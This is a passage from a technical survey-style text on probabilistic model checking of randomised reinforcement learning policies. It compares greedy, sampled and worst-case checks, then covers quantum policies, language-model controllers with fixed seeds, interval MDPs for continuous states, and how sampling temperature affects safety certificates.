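Without a step limit, the bound is useless for any positive $\varepsilon$, and softmax gives every available action a positive probability. As the section on branching-time formulas explained, whether a memoryless policy in a finite MDP reaches a target with probability 0, 1 or something in between depends only on which actions have positive probability. Since a softmax policy includes all of them, training cannot change which of these cases holds. Such a policy avoids failure with certainty only if every other scheduler does too. If failure remains possible from every state the system can enter before failing, a softmax policy eventually fails with probability 1, however well it was trained.

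A useful safety requirement for a sampled policy therefore needs a step limit, a tolerated failure probability, or both. To keep the machine's failure probability below 1% over 10,000 steps, the fatal action can have a probability of at most about one in a million per step. Its score must then be at least 13.8 below the safe action's score.

### Testing the three checks on trained policies

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compared all three checks on the same policies. An earlier tool, COOL-MC, accepted randomised policies but checked only their most likely actions. The paper's new method uses the policies' actual action probabilities.

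The method starts in the initial state and computes the network's action probabilities there. It adds to an MDP only the actions with positive probability and the states they can lead to, then repeats this for each new state. Next, it averages the transition probabilities using the formula for the induced chain from the first section. In the paper's example, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.2, which contributes $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ to the probability of moving from $A$ to $B$. Finally, Storm checks the resulting Markov chain.

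The method only queries the network, so it works for networks of any size. But it requires finite sets of states and actions, and a memoryless policy.

Gross and Spieker trained three policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that learns a distribution over actions. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent on a grid has to keep away from two moving obstacles. The networks had two layers, with 64 neurons for Freeway and Avoidance and 1,024 for Crazy Climber. The checks gave these probabilities:

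| Event | Greedy policy | Sampled policy | Maximum over all schedulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken gets across | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Freeway: it turns back to the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber: the player collides with an object | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoidance: the agent collides in under 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |

In Crazy Climber, the greedy check gave a collision probability of 0, but the sampled policy eventually collides with probability 1. Anyone who relied on the greedy check and then let the controller sample would have wrongly believed that the controller was safe.

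The policy may have played well even though its collision probability was 1. It earned one point for each level it climbed and averaged about 76 points near the end of training, which fits a small risk at each step, like that of the machine with the fatal action. Because the collision requirement had no step limit, even a tiny risk at each step was enough to give a probability of 1. If the policy gave every action a positive probability, an untrained softmax network would have received the same result. A check with a step limit, as in Avoidance, would have shown more about how well the policy plays.

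The other three results agree, but this is weak evidence that the greedy check usually works. In one of them, every check gave 1. In Avoidance, the agent's choices may have made little difference. The full model has 15,625 states, or $25^3$, which fits a grid of 25 cells with one agent and two obstacles. The greedy policy reached only 625, or $25^2$, which suggests that the agent never left its cell. Under the sampled policy, the agent moved around but collided just as often.

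The next table gives the number of states, the number of transitions and the total time in seconds for each check:

| Event | Greedy policy | Sampled policy | All schedulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: gets across | 123 / 340 / 2.5 | 496 / 2,000 / 11 | 496 / 2,800 / 0.06 |
| Freeway: turns back | 21 / 36 / 0.5 | 272 / 1,120 / 6 | 272 / 1,552 / 0.07 |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 8,192 / 32,768 / 146 | 40,960 / 270,336 / 1,313 | 40,960 / 385,024 / 0.4 |
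| Avoidance: collides | 625 / 8,698 / 1.5 | 15,625 / 892,165 / 1,325 | 15,625 / 1,529,185 / 2.0 |

Nearly all of the time spent checking the sampled policy went into building the model, which includes querying the network in every state. The check over all schedulers doesn't need the network and never took more than two seconds. The greedy check was faster than the sampled one because it visited fewer states.

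The paper's table shows that the sampled policy reached every state of the MDP in all four cases and that only the number of transitions was smaller, although the text describes the full MDP as having more states than the other two models. Building only the reachable part can save a lot of memory for a greedy policy, but little for a policy that occasionally tries every action.

### Policies that run on noisy hardware

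*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) applies the exact check to policies that run on quantum circuits. Measuring a quantum circuit gives a random result, so these policies are randomised, and hardware noise changes their action probabilities. The method computes the probabilities with and without an assumed type of noise, builds a Markov chain for each case and checks it with Storm.

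The Ski task shows how far the result of a greedy check can be from a randomised policy's actual probability of success. The player starts in state 1 and has to reach state 6 by choosing "left" in odd states and "right" in even ones. A wrong choice often causes a crash. A conventional policy reached the goal with probability 0.45 and a quantum policy with probability 0.437. If a wrong choice always caused a crash, the player would have to make five correct choices in a row, each with a probability of about 0.85 on average. The greedy version of such a policy, which always takes the most likely action, would reach the goal with probability 1 if the correct action were the most likely in all five states, and with probability 0 otherwise.

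Noise usually made the quantum policies worse, but in Ski a low level of amplitude damping noise raised the success probability to 27% above that of the conventional policy. A check without noise therefore may not give the best case.

The paper calls its model exact if the noise in training matches the assumed noise. But once the circuit's settings are fixed after training, the model's exactness depends on whether the assumed noise matches the noise under which the policy runs. Results verified on a Markov chain built for one noise level may not hold for a device with another.

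### Randomness drawn once

Language models also draw each word or part of a word at random from a distribution. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used open models such as Gemma and Llama to control simple tasks, including driving a taxi without running out of fuel. Their tool describes each state in a prompt and translates the model's answer into an action. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, which turns the model into an MD scheduler.

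Verifying the model with one fixed seed gives a result that is exact for that seed but may not hold for other seeds, or for a model that samples a new action at every step. Suppose the model outputs a fatal action 1% of the time in the machine's one working state. With a fixed seed, it outputs the same action every time, so the machine never fails for 99% of seeds and fails at once for the other 1%. A tool that checked a single seed would most likely find no failures, but if the model samples a new action at each step, the machine eventually fails with probability 1.

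If the system never returns to a state, fixing the policy's choices with a seed gives the same survival probability, averaged over seeds, as drawing a new choice at each visit. Suppose the system passes through 100 different states, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal choice. About 37% of seeds are then safe, and the system also has about a 37% chance of surviving if the policy draws a new choice at each state. But verifying the policy with any single seed still gives a survival probability of either 0 or 1.

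Gross and colleagues left exact verification of randomised language models to future work because Ollama, which they used to run the models, gave no access to the probabilities of the models' answers. Exact verification would also require adding up the probabilities of all answers that lead to the same action.

Some training methods deliberately draw their randomness once per run. Montenegro and colleagues distinguish *action-based* exploration, which adds noise to every action and gives an MR scheduler, from *parameter-based* exploration, which adds noise to the network's parameters before each run and then follows the resulting deterministic policy to the end. The second is a mixed strategy. If we averaged its action probabilities in each state and built the induced chain from them, we would in general check the wrong policy. For the machine, if 1% of the drawn policies are fatal, the true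 failure probability is 0.01, but the averaged chain fails with probability 1.

### Policies on continuous states

Building a chain state by state is impossible if the state consists of real numbers, such as a car's position and speed. Bacci and Parker handle randomised policies in this setting by grouping similar states into regions and computing a range of probabilities for each action. This produces an *interval MDP*, whose transition probabilities are given as ranges, as in the interval Markov chains of the previous section.

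For each region, a solver first finds the network's lowest and highest scores for each action. An action's probability is highest when its score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. Suppose that in some region the score for "brake" lies between 1 and 2 and the score for "accelerate" between −1 and 0. The probability of accelerating is then at most $1/(1+e^{1}) \approx 0.27$ and at least $1/(1+e^{3}) \approx 0.05$. The printed formula for the upper bound uses 1 minus the lowest score of each other action, rather than the lowest score itself. This is probably a misprint, since the printed formula can give a value below the true probability.

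The method then computes where each action can lead from the region and continues from there for a fixed number of steps $k$. In the finished model, an imaginary opponent chooses which part of the region the system is in and the exact probabilities within their ranges. Because the policy's true probabilities are among the opponent's options, the highest failure probability the opponent can cause is an upper bound on the real one for every starting state in the initial region.

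If the ranges are wide, the bound may be too high to be useful. Suppose the true probability of failure is 0.1 per step but the range is from 0.1 to 0.3. Over seven steps, the true probability of failure is 0.52 and the bound is 0.92. The method therefore splits a region until, within each part, no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold. To decide where to split, it samples the policy at 1,000 points in the region.

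Bacci and Parker tested the method on three PPO policies. One hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing, one controls a car that must not run into the car ahead, and one balances a pendulum upright. The physical systems contain no chance events, so a greedy policy would either certainly fail or certainly succeed from each starting state. Any failure probability strictly between 0 and 1 comes from the policy's own sampling. Some of the results were:

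| Task | Shape of regions | Threshold | Reuse of regions | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, many starting states | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 20 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, many starting states | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 20 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, many starting states | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 7 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | octagons | 0.33 | no | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
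| Pendulum | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 6 | 0.057 | 71 |

"Reuse" means that the method doesn't build a new region if it lies inside one it has already visited. This saves time but can make the bound less precise. For the ball, rectangles with reuse gave a bound of 0.63, although the octagon results prove that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps. The other positive bounds may be loose too, so they are not evidence that the policies fail.

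The numbers of steps are typically the largest the method could handle in three hours. Seven steps are very few for a car, and small risks matter most over long periods. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list rare failures over long runs among the field's open problems.

### Requirements that only rank the actions

Many verification tools for neural networks avoid long runs altogether and check one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its network has the outputs $y_0$ for "forward", $y_1$ for "left" and $y_2$ for "right". The safety requirement is

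$$\max(y_1,y_2) > y_0$$

for every input close to the given situation, to allow for sensor errors. If the tool proves this, a greedy robot never moves forward in that situation.

A robot that samples its actions might still drive towards the obstacle. If the outputs are probabilities, the requirement guarantees only that "forward" has a probability below 1/2. Probabilities of 0.49 for "forward", 0.50 for "left" and 0.01 for "right" satisfy it, but the robot then drives towards the obstacle almost half the time.

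The same tools can check a stronger requirement that also works for sampling. Let $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the scores before the softmax function. The probability of "forward" is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\max(z_1,z_2) - z_0 \ge \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best alternative has to score at least 6.9 more than "forward". This is still a comparison of outputs, but with a margin, so a tool that can check the ranking can check this too. If the unsafe actions together have probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the robot takes one within $k$ steps with probability at most $k\varepsilon$.

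The survey also covers methods it calls probabilistic. For single decisions, these methods estimate how often uncertain *inputs* lead to an unsafe output. They can do this for a purely greedy policy and, despite their name, don't necessarily account for a policy that samples its actions.

### When the verified policy is not the deployed one

If we verify a policy's true probabilities and then deploy it greedily, the certificate covers the randomised policy from the end of training, but not the deployed controller. The robot with two exits, for example, passes the check but never leaves once deployed. Greedy deployment can also be more dangerous than sampling. Suppose a policy chooses once among three routes with probabilities 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34, and only the last leads to a crash. The sampled policy crashes with probability 0.34, but the greedy one crashes with probability 1 because it always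 takes the most probable route.

The sampled policy's failure probability still bounds the greedy policy's, but only weakly. With $n$ actions, the most likely action always has a probability of at least $1/n$, so the sampled policy follows any greedy run of $k$ steps with at least $1/n^k$ times the probability that the greedy policy does. The greedy policy's probability of failing within $k$ steps is therefore at most $n^k$ times the sampled policy's. With three actions and ten steps, that factor is 59,049.

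No such factor exists in the reverse case, where we verify the greedy policy but let the controller sample. The greedy failure probability can be exactly 0 while the sampled one is close to 1, as in Crazy Climber. The same problem arises if engineers resume training a verified greedy policy on the real system, because the policy starts to explore again. Further training also changes the network, so they would have to repeat the check even without exploration.

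For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, small amounts of noise often have only small effects. Montenegro and colleagues study policies that add random noise of size $\sigma$ to a deterministic policy. Let $J_{\sigma}$ be the expected return with noise and $J_0$ the expected return without it. They prove that

$$\lvert J_{0} - J_{\sigma}\rvert \le L\,\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions to which the policy adds noise, and $L$ limits how strongly the return can react to a change in the policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* applies the same bound to expected costs. With $L=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $d=4$, the difference is at most 0.4. If the noisy policy stays at least 0.4 below a cost limit, the policy without noise therefore also respects the limit. Less noise makes the gap smaller but can slow down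 learning.

The bound requires a finite $L$. A vehicle that drives exactly along the edge of a cliff is safe without noise, but any symmetrical steering noise, however small, sends it over the edge at the first step with probability 1/2. Its crash probability jumps from 0 to at least 1/2, so no finite $L$ works. For noise in the actions, $L$ can also grow with the length of the run.

Policies sampled from the same network can also differ, because many programs divide the scores by a *temperature* before applying softmax. For the scores 4.6 and 0 from the start of this section, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of the second action from 1% to 9%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.01%. If that action is fatal, the failure probability over 100 steps is above 0.999 at temperature 2, 0.63 at temperature 1 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. The certificate therefore has to specify the temperature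 as well as the network.

Even when a policy is greedy in both the check and the deployment, the surrounding software can change which action is taken. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of small policy networks directly, and COOL-MC checks the greedy policy. This is the right check because all the policies in the paper are deterministic. If the network's preferred action is unavailable, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. A controller that instead took the highest-scoring available action would be a different scheduler, and the certificate would not cover it.

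Such differences can matter even if they affect few states. In one of Gross's experiments, the language model adjusted a network to match a list of optimal actions more closely. The network then matched 98.4% of the list but no longer met its safety requirement. Another correction, based on the model checker's result, fixed this.

One way to cover both greedy and sampled deployment is to remove unlikely actions before the check. For example, we could keep only the actions to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.05, build the MDP with only those actions, and compute the highest failure probability over all its schedulers. If there are at most 20 actions, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.05, so it is kept and the result is an upper bound on the greedy policy's failure probability. The bound also holds for a policy that samples from the remaining actions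 at any temperature, as long as the deployed controller removes the same actions as the check.
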